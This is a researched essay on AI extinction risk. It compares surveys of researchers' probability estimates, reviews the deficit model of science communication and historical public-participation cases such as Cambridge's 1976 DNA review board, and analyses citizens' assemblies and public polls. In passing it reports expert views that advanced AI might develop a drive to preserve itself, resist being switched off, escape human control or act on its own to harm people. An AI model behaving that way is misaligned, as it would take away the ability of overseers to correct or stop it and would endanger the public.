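Lambert agrees that "fear sells" but rejects both explanations for Coxon's post. He thinks it was opportunistic, since nobody involved, including Coxon, expected it to spread so far. It looked like a well-planned campaign because, as he points out, Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another critic of the AI race, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day.

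People who profit from alarm about AI have a reason to exaggerate the risk of extinction, but the risk may still be real. Their interest is a reason to discount their warnings and look for independent evidence. The same caution applies to anyone who profits when people feel safe. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company builds competing AI models, objected to restricting superintelligence to "a few institutions" and was surprised to find the discussion "so filled with doom", according to Semafor. There are no statistics on AI extinction, so the nearest substitute is to survey large numbers of researchers, most of whom have less to gain from either alarm or calm.

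### What researchers say when asked

The largest of these surveys covered worries rather than probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers between 2020 and early 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey; the rate for those who finished it was 5.3%. The analysis covers 4,260 people, 77% of whom worked at universities or research organisations. Respondents who gave their country of work were based in 92 countries.

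When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer named existential risk. The paper presents this as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks. But even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6% of answers. Another 4.0% concerned alignment and control, and 1.0% concerned human disempowerment, which are both part of the usual explanation of how AI could lead to extinction. The researchers could give each answer up to three labels, so these three groups may overlap, and together they make up between 4.0% and 8.4% of answers. The higher figure would put them close to misinformation, at 8.8%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting by hand, also says that the 3% figure gives an incomplete picture.

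Just over half of the respondents thought that AI had more benefits than risks, and only 9% thought the opposite. But as Tech Brew (2025) pointed out, they took the survey in the summer of 2024, before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

Field emailed 1,090 people to find out why experts disagree, and the 111 responses he received fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control, tends to think they can switch it off if it misbehaves, and wants AGI sooner. The other sees advanced AI as an agent that people may not be able to control, and expects it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents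 must think the risks are generally overstated but still warrant researchers' concern.

The group that sees AI as a tool knew less about safety research. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. His data support this only modestly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. He also had respondents read a short passage, which for some was a warning by Stuart Russell or another writer, and it hardly changed their minds.

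The most widely quoted probabilities come from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in autumn 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 1,321 people answered the survey's broadest question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, giving a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some people gave very large numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction.

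Campaigners have made too much of these figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the lower one, rounded to 38%, soon after it claims "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat. If 38% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, 62% put it lower. The figure shows that a large minority is very worried, which falls short of a consensus.

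O'Donovan and colleagues object to the survey itself. They note that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it, and they argue that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they could foresee the future and tells us little about how uncertain they are. Someone who has no idea can still write down 5%. But asking people for their single greatest worry also leaves out a lot, including how likely they think any other danger is.

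The 2023 figures are now old. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer ones, and Grace replied that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon. But in November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as its human comparison.

More recently, the 59 summit attendees gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 on the chance of a disaster caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The experts also said how their answers would change with the speed of AI progress. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and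 catastrophic risk* (2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could favour that policy because of job losses or cyberattacks rather than extinction.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, with no date | Median 5% |
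| O'Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 | 3,718 authors of AI papers | Their one greatest worry about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | A panel of AI experts | Chance by 2100 that AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

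### Why the surveys do not contradict each other

Imagine a researcher called Anil who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity and is certain that it is already spreading false news. In a survey that asked for his greatest worry, he would write "misinformation" and be among the 97% who did not name existential risk. If another survey asked for the probability of extinction, his answer of 5% would be exactly the median. A headline saying that only 3% of researchers worry about extinction would be wrong about Anil, and so would one saying that he expects it.

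The surveys also reached very different people. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is absurd is unlikely to attend a summit about it. The lowest estimate among the 59 attendees was 5%, the same as the median in the 2023 survey. One critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, and had given them memos by prominent members of the same community. The organisers acknowledged that the sample was self-selected but thought the memos had less influence than the critic supposed. The audience at the Harvard book talk shows how strong self-selection can be. They answered almost the same question as the researchers in 2023, and their median before the talk was in the 40–60% range.

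Self-selection may have affected the University College London survey too. About 95% of the people invited did not finish it, and nobody knows whether they were more or less worried than those who did.

The questions also covered different outcomes. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, a distinction that a single figure for both would obscure. The forecasting panel's question included disasters that most people would survive, so its median for extinction alone could be no higher than the median for that question.

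Part of the disagreement is about how fast AI will advance. In the panel's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The same experts put the risk five times as high in the rapid scenario. Two experts could therefore agree on how dangerous such systems would be but give very different estimates of the risk, because one expects the systems much sooner.

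The estimates that reached the public in 2026 mostly came without this detail. Hubinger's figure was for the next decade, Irving's 50% had no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* notes. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number in the statement quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), but he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Because their time frames and conditions differ, the figures, which range from 10% to 70%, are not directly comparable.

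### Does a warning need a consensus?

People who warn about extinction can accept all of this and say that it doesn't matter. If four out of ten engineers put the chance of an aircraft crashing at 10% or more, the airline would ground it without waiting for the rest to agree. If it flew anyway, passengers would be furious to learn afterwards that nobody had told them. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and calls this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

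The 2023 survey can be read in the same way. Suppose that the 38% who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more all meant exactly 10%, and that everybody else meant zero. The average would still be

0.38 × 10% = 3.8%

The 3.8% figure is a minimum, because many of the other researchers did not answer zero. It applies only if AI can outperform humans at every task, and it gives every researcher's guess equal weight, which a critic could reject. But a 3.8% chance of disaster would be unacceptable in an aircraft.

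*four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a forum discussion, rejects the idea that people should act on an extreme risk only when they are at least 95% sure of it. It also cites the forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning an election. Most people took this to mean that Trump would probably lose, and they were shocked when he won. Some officials may already consider AI too risky. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of national security workers, 61% said that the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI had reached or passed the limit they would set for continuing the push to keep America ahead.

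The critics answer that Nanda's 10%, like any other p(doom), isn't based on a record of past failures. An engineer who finds a crack in a wing can point to earlier aircraft that crashed with similar cracks, and a drug regulator can count the patients who died in a trial. Without such a record, estimates vary widely. In one forecasting tournament on existential risk, the 95th percentile for extinction from AI by 2100 was 37% and the 5th percentile was about one in a million, even without the seven people who answered zero. Those estimates differ by a factor of almost 400,000, and an airline whose engineers disagreed that much would conclude that they had no reliable method.

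*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the 2023 question. The models' estimate is twice the researchers' median, but it adds little independent evidence because the models learned from text that people wrote, including a great deal of discussion about p(doom).

Still, the lack of a failure record undermines LeCun's estimate of almost zero as much as Yampolskiy's near-certainty. An airline whose engineers disagreed this much about the risk of a crash would not carry passengers on the basis of the lowest estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concedes that nobody can find an "objective" probability but argues that expert estimates are important for policy. That seems right as long as the estimates come with reasons that other people can check, because otherwise anyone could stop a new technology by claiming a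 high probability of disaster.

The critics have a strong case against presenting extinction as something experts know, but their case for saying nothing is weak. An accurate warning could say that some well-informed researchers put the risk above 10%, others think it negligible, and nobody has a reliable way to tell who is right. It would be less dramatic than Coxon's post, but most people would probably still find it alarming.

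His claim about what the people building AI believe is harder to check. Lambert thinks a substantial group of lab staff hold similar views, though he is not sure they are a majority. The University College London survey found that about the same share of respondents in industry and in universities named existential risk, but industry includes many companies that build nothing like a frontier model. None of these surveys was designed to measure opinion inside Anthropic or OpenAI. The companies could measure it themselves by asking staff for a probability, a date and a reason in an anonymous survey, and publishing the answers.

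## The case that the public needs a say more than a briefing

Even an accurate warning would leave AI companies to decide what to do about the danger. Advocates of public participation object to this more than to any gap in what people know. They also distrust the phrase "informing the public", because it suggests that people will agree with the experts once they know the facts.

### The trouble with the deficit model

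That is the deficit model. *Constructing the public in public perceptions research* quotes a definition in which the public is "deficient" and science is "sufficient". Critics often link the model to the Bodmer report of 1985, in which the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, urged scientists to explain their work to the public. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne traced such efforts to a fear among scientists and policymakers that people could not or would not understand the "correct" messages about risk. *Mapping mental models of science communication* notes that key assumptions of the model lack empirical support. Learning more about a scientific issue may not change people's opinions, or may drive them further apart.

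The model fits AI only partly. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their 2024 survey of researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups picked the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed much more about benefits. Among the public, 36% did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with under 1% of the researchers.

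Some of that disagreement may come from ignorance, but some may come from different interests. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked whether companies should be free to train AI on copyrighted work without consent. Of 76 AI practitioners, 31% were in favour, compared with 4% of 212 members of the public. These percentages are rough because the volunteers came from mailing lists and social media. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners' pay and careers may benefit from faster research. A novelist who objects to a company copying her book may still object after learning how the technology works.

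Researchers seem to worry more about the public misunderstanding AI than about its lack of involvement. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for their single greatest worry, 5.4% of answers (about 200) concerned people misunderstanding AI, and 0.1% (about four) concerned the public's lack of involvement.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Wynne based his criticism on interviews with farmers in the hills of north-west England. In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto their land. Officials first said it would have no effect. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks, then extended the ban indefinitely.

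The scientists had expected the caesium to pass through the sheep once and then stay locked in the soil, as it does in the lowland clay they had studied. But in the acid peat of the hills it stays mobile, so the grass took it up again and the sheep kept eating it. The bans initially covered about 9,000 British farms, and the last ended only in 2012 (Nisbet 2026, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*).

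The scientists also ignored what the farmers knew. They advised the farmers to keep their lambs until the radioactivity fell, although hill farms do not have enough valley grass to feed a full crop of lambs through the autumn. Some farmers who waited lost their compensation because they had not sold in time. Later the scientists tested bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, by spreading it on fenced plots with sheep inside. The farmers pointed out that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, then quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

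A leaflet about radiation would not have fixed any of this. The farmers had stopped trusting the scientists because they spoke with complete certainty, turned out to be wrong and did not admit it. According to Nisbet, some of the trust returned when farmers helped the monitoring teams take measurements and discussed the results with them. Farmers also came to trust a local research institute whose staff were open about uncertainty, but they never regained their trust in central government.

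The case shows less than some of its admirers suppose. The farmers' best criticisms were about sheep, their specialty, and they did not work out what caesium does in peat. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who re-examined the case, argue for separating expertise from political rights. On their view, a farmer's advice on the experiment deserves attention because he knows about sheep, but his right to vote does not depend on what he knows. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review of a book that took Wynne's study as a model, concluded that the local people in the book's cases had great difficulty understanding the science.

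Marta, the school secretary, knows things about chatbots in a school office that nobody at Anthropic knows, and a company that asked her might build a better product. But nobody has experience of living with superintelligence, so her claim to a say about extinction has to rest on her rights as someone whose life is at stake, rather than on expertise. How much risk to accept in return for new medicines depends on what people value, and a machine learning researcher has no special authority on that.

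### Asilomar leaves the neighbours out

Biologists faced a similar question in the 1970s, when they learned to join genes from one organism to the DNA of another. The technique, recombinant DNA, might have produced a bacterium that spread a new disease. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues to voluntarily halt two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, these were giving bacteria resistance they did not already have, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass on.

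The following February, scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where AI researchers would draw up their own principles in 2017. A few journalists and legal experts also attended. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, writes that the meeting was about the conditions for the research, not whether it should happen. The resulting approach ranked experiments by hazard and matched each level with precautions. America's National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment from P1 to P4. Nobody suggested that people living near the laboratories should help manage the risk.

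According to Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, radical and reformist scientists agreed on open discussion but not on who should decide. The radicals wanted the public to help choose what research to do. The reformists thought scientists should take the lead because they could judge whether the benefits outweighed the risks. A statement in the record of a 1977 congressional hearing, *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research*, expressed the radicals' view: "Those at risk must be involved in making the choice."

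### Cambridge asks its own citizens

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in February 1976 it advertised a public meeting in a local newspaper's classified notices. The notice said Harvard would "renovate" space for work on cells, tumours, viruses and plasmids, but it did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. Some Harvard biologists who thought the plan unsafe then brought in a city councillor, and in June a Boston weekly ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard".

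The story reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking. He called public hearings. In a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he tells the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople who did not know them. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the halt by three months.

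The city also set up a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained in a letter to the council why he had not filled it with scientists (City of Cambridge, 1976). He wrote that the issue had arisen because scientists disagreed, and that it would be hard to find a knowledgeable one without a preconceived view. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, since the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He himself chose nine residents, including a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital, a former mayor, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. They were laypeople in the sense that none of them did biology research, as Cambridge Day notes, but they were not a random sample of the city.

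Sullivan gave them the NIH guidelines and a lot of material from both sides. They could hire consultants with his approval, and they could ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the universities' safety committees. They met twice a week for about four months and ran themselves like a jury. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation.

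In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead, on conditions slightly stricter than the national ones. Vellucci wanted a complete ban. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that when Vellucci's proposal failed, he joined the other councillors in voting the board's recommendations into law. The new rules banned P4 work and created a city committee to oversee the universities' own committees. According to the National Library of Medicine, they also put laboratory technicians on the universities' committees and required safety training. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, prominent scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board.

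The rules restricted researchers. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore complained that the city now forbade experiments that the NIH allowed. The board's review was also incomplete. It said that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were outside its task. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, thinks the debate almost entirely ignored people who might misuse DNA on purpose, such as bioterrorists.

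Still, a group of non-specialists had understood a difficult technical dispute well enough to write workable rules, without panicking. Industry even came to like the rules. The biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge for its site in 1980 partly because the city had already debated the issue, while neighbouring towns might still have to. In Somerville, which had no rules, 200 residents turned out to discuss another company's laboratory, and the company gave up on the site. Scheffler argues that local rules helped the Boston area become the densest biotechnology cluster in the world. Being close to Harvard and MIT surely helped too.

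### What has been tried for AI

Several places have asked ordinary people about AI, usually through a citizens' assembly, in which a group chosen partly by lottery studies a subject and makes recommendations. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, sent letters to 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 volunteered, and a weighted lottery chose 40 of the volunteers to reflect the region's mix of ages, education and politics.

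Over four days they heard a professor from the centre explain how AI works and what it takes to build it, questioned experts, and discussed regulation with two members of parliament. They then wrote 20 proposals, which do not bind the Swiss government. The proposals include a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI ethics, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and limits on how far AI systems may make decisions by themselves.

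On average, participants reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the start. This is roughly what the deficit model would predict, but they had also spent four days talking to one another, and the exit survey cannot separate the effect of those conversations from that of the teaching. Their main teacher worked for an AI centre that had organised and helped pay for the event, and among other things the participants proposed lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as a possible recipient. They rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They may have been right, but people new to a subject find it hard to notice what a speaker has left out.

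The assembly also said little about loss of control, the risk that worries Coxon. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than said the same about job losses. But loss of control was not among the five main issues the participants chose.

Other exercises had narrower subjects. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI. They considered bias, accuracy, the environmental effects of data centres and the possible benefits for county services, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations (New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*). In Ireland, a jury of 24 met between September and December 2024 to consider AI in healthcare and called for strong legislation (The Irish Times' *Regulator sought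 for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025). An Irish parliamentary committee has since recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI, and Fine Gael repeated the request in June 2026 (*Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In Edinburgh that spring, 99 people attended a one-day assembly of stakeholders, and the resulting recommendations included holding a citizens' assembly (the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*).

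The developers Anthropic and Meta have both consulted the public, but remained free to ignore the answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. That year Meta and Stanford University also held a deliberative poll about chatbots, which surveyed people before and after they read balanced material and talked in small groups.

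These exercises were all mainly about how to use or regulate AI. None centred on whether people want AGI at all, which Lazar and Pascal thought was the first question. The Cambridge board, by contrast, had to say whether the laboratory could open.

### Information and power

A say is of little use without information. Anyone in Cambridge could have gone to Harvard's meeting in February 1976, but the notice gave them no reason to. Residents began to use their power only after a newspaper reported the danger, and the board then needed 100 hours to reach a decision. Advocates of participation therefore want warnings and briefings too, even if they sometimes talk as though the public had to choose between being informed and having a say.

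Information without a say can be just as useless. The Cumbrian farmers knew why the bentonite experiment would fail, and it made no difference because nobody had to listen to them. Cambridge's board was only advisory too, but it reported to a city that had a laboratory within its borders and legal power over public health. An assembly on AI needs a similar connection to somebody who can stop a project, and that connection has to be maintained. By 1980, Cambridge's oversight committee had lost too many members to function, and the council had accidentally repealed its DNA rules two years earlier. The city revived the rules after Biogen asked about them.

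Local power is limited because the work can move. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and one of Biogen's founders, feared that the Cambridge rules would delay him and did important gene-cloning experiments at a British government laboratory instead. An AI company could likewise build a data centre elsewhere. The danger from AI is also less local than that of a 1970s laboratory, which fell mostly on its neighbours. A Swiss assembly can do little about a superintelligence built in California, and an American assembly would have no right to accept the risk on behalf of Kenyans.

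Some people therefore want a global assembly. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose one that is independent of both the labs and national governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, the hunters would all rather catch a stag together, but they settle for a hare if they stop trusting the others to stay at their posts. If the comparison holds, the labs and governments need a way to check on one another and a witness they all believe, rather than a world power to force them to slow down.

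A trusted assembly might help if the US and Chinese governments would each slow down once they were sure the other would too. But better assurance will not stop the race if each would rather win, as Trump's reason for rejecting a slowdown suggests.

A world lottery would be fair in one respect, because a Kenyan farmer would have the same chance of a seat as Sam Altman. With 1,000 seats and eight billion people, that chance would be one in eight million. Nearly everyone would have to trust strangers to decide for them, and no world council exists to turn the strangers' decision into law, as Cambridge's council did. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for public involvement in technology, has also suggested smaller steps, such as having citizens review AI summits and scientific reports (The Living Library). The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for which it acts as secretariat, made recommendations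 in July 2026 for bringing citizens into the next UN dialogue on AI governance. These steps would be easier to arrange than a world assembly, but governments could still listen to the citizens without changing their plans.

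## Does the public know less than the experts? The survey evidence

People who want the public warned about AI and people who want it consulted both tend to assume that most people know little about the danger. By late 2026, this was true on some measures and false on others. In one survey, about a third of Americans named AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of human extinction. When a pollster raised the subject, nearly three-quarters said they were concerned. On a short quiz about AI, Americans scored about as well as they would have by tossing a coin.

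### Naming AI without a hint

In the strictest of these tests, the Existential Risk Observatory asks people to name three likely causes of human extinction. Each wave covers about 300 American adults who are fluent in English and have signed up for paid studies on the website Prolific. The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 34% in August 2026.

With samples this small, some of the movement could be luck. If a share *p* of *n* people gives an answer, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). For the latest wave this gives

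1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 300) = 5.4 points

so the true share among people of this kind is probably between 29% and 39%. The margin on a change between two waves is wider, because both waves contain error. For the rise from 24% to 34% it is

1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 300) = 7.2 points

| Wave | Named AI | Margin of error | Rise since the wave before | Margin on the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
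| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 | 5 points | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 | 3 points | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 | 9 points | ±6.3 |
| By August 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 | 10 points | ±7.2 |

The last two rises are larger than chance would easily produce, but the rise from 12% to 15% is not. The first rise exceeds its margin of error by so little that rounding could explain the excess.

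These calculations assume that the 300 people are a random sample of the population, but Prolific's members chose to join. People who earn money from online studies probably hear more about AI than most people do, in which case 34% is too high for the country as a whole. This bias matters less for the trend, as long as it stays about the same from wave to wave. The Observatory does not think the 34% means much by itself, partly because some respondents clearly don't take the questions seriously. But joke answers could explain the rise only if they had become more common or if more of them were now about robots.

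Readers of the December 2025 results objected that the question misses people who know about the risk but rank three others above it. Yann LeCun, for example, would presumably count as unaware. The Existential Risk Observatory doubted that this had much effect, because it thought few people have three other serious worries about extinction. That seems too quick, since nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change come to mind easily, as they did for Marta. The Observatory had also tried asking for a probability of extinction, but many people who saw no existential risk from AI still wrote down a number, sometimes a high one.

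### Worry when a pollster raises the subject

Far more people say they are worried about AI when asked than mention it unprompted. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after Coxon's post, found that 73% of Americans were concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When they had to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. This matches the experts who put weapons and cyberattacks at the top of their list.

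Quinnipiac also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 3% had a lot. This distrust complicates any plan to rely on the companies to warn the public.

Other pollsters also found majorities that month. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) cited a Politico poll in which most respondents believed the industry's warnings that its technology could destroy humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported nearly the same figure on the same day, so they may describe one poll. In the Tribune article, about two-thirds saw a "moderate risk", which does not necessarily mean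 they were afraid.

In a poll on policy published in October by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). This high level of agreement is unsurprising.

### How much the wording matters

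YouGov has the longest-running question about extinction. It asks "How concerned, if at all, are you" that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". A commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* thought this wording probably biased the results. Someone new to the idea learns from the question that somebody takes it seriously, and it may feel reckless to be unconcerned about the end of the human race.

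Small differences in a survey question can change the answers a lot. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 adults in an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. About eight months later, only 27% of the 3,008 registered voters in another poll thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The fear is unlikely to have halved while other measures of concern held steady or rose. Some of the gap may arise because registered voters differ somewhat from adults in general. People might also think AI could destroy humanity, in the sense of wrecking civilisation, without expecting everyone to die.

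Some of the worry is not specifically about AI. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without saying which, 41% were concerned.

People also agree with many statements about AI. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% agreed with both. A newspaper could use the same survey to support either a negative or a positive headline.

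Answers about policy depend just as much on the options offered. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many must have supported both. The institute campaigns for such measures. Quinnipiac asked people to pick one of four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Most people seem to want slower development, but fewer support a full stop when a milder option is available.

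Even people who expect extinction may not act as if they do. In the June 2026 poll that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only about 2% of voters both thought so and ranked AI among their two most important issues. Among all voters, 6% ranked it that high. Jain suggests that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. Another commenter on the forum post saw a similar pattern with climate change. More than half of young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed, but support for green parties did not surge. Voters may also see no point in ranking AI high if they think neither party would do anything about it.

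### Awareness and worry have not risen together

Two other survey series, both from Pew Research Center, help to show what has changed. One asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the results since 2021. The other asks how much people have heard or read about AI, and *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers.

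| Year | Named AI unprompted as an extinction risk | Concerned that AI will end the human race | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Heard "a lot" about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | — | — | 37% | — |
| 2022 | 7% | — | 38% | 26% |
| 2023 | 12% | 46% | 52% | 33% |
| 2024 | 15% | 36% | 51% | 40% |
| 2025 | 24% | 37% in March, 43% in June | 50% | 47% |
| 2026 | 34% | — | 52% | 48% |

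Prompted concern about extinction fell by ten points between YouGov's 2023 poll and the one from late 2024 that MarketingProfs reported. The samples were about 20,800 and 1,110 people, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Meanwhile, the share of people naming AI unprompted was slowly growing. Anyone who followed only YouGov's question would have missed this and concluded in 2024 that the public was losing interest in the danger. By June 2025, prompted concern had regained most of what it had lost (YouGov, 2025).

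Pew's measure of concern about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly moved since. People's reasons for concern may have changed without affecting this measure. Someone who was concerned about AI in 2023 because students used it to write their homework, and who has since learned that its developers fear it could cause human extinction, would give Pew the same answer both times.

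### More worried than the experts

Pew asked experts the same question and found them much less concerned than the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024. In the survey, 51% of the public and 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited.

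The public therefore seems more worried than the experts, at least about AI in daily life, contrary to the complaint that it is too relaxed. But the comparison is limited, most importantly because Pew asked only about daily life. Evan Hubinger could be excited about AI that helps people with their tax returns and still put the chance of extinction at more than 10%. Pew's experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered subjects such as business and ethics as well as technical research. Pew did not weight their answers, and says they represent only the experts who responded. They also answered well before the events of 2026.

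The experts were about as concerned as the public about some risks. Seventy percent of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. The public was much more concerned about job losses (56% were highly concerned, compared with 25% of experts) and about people losing touch with one another (57%, compared with 37%).

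Part of the explanation is that the two groups expect AI to affect them differently. Among the experts, 76% thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Another 43% of the public expected it to harm them. A computer scientist and a cashier can agree about how AI will affect shops and still feel differently about it, because the cashier works in one and the computer scientist doesn't.

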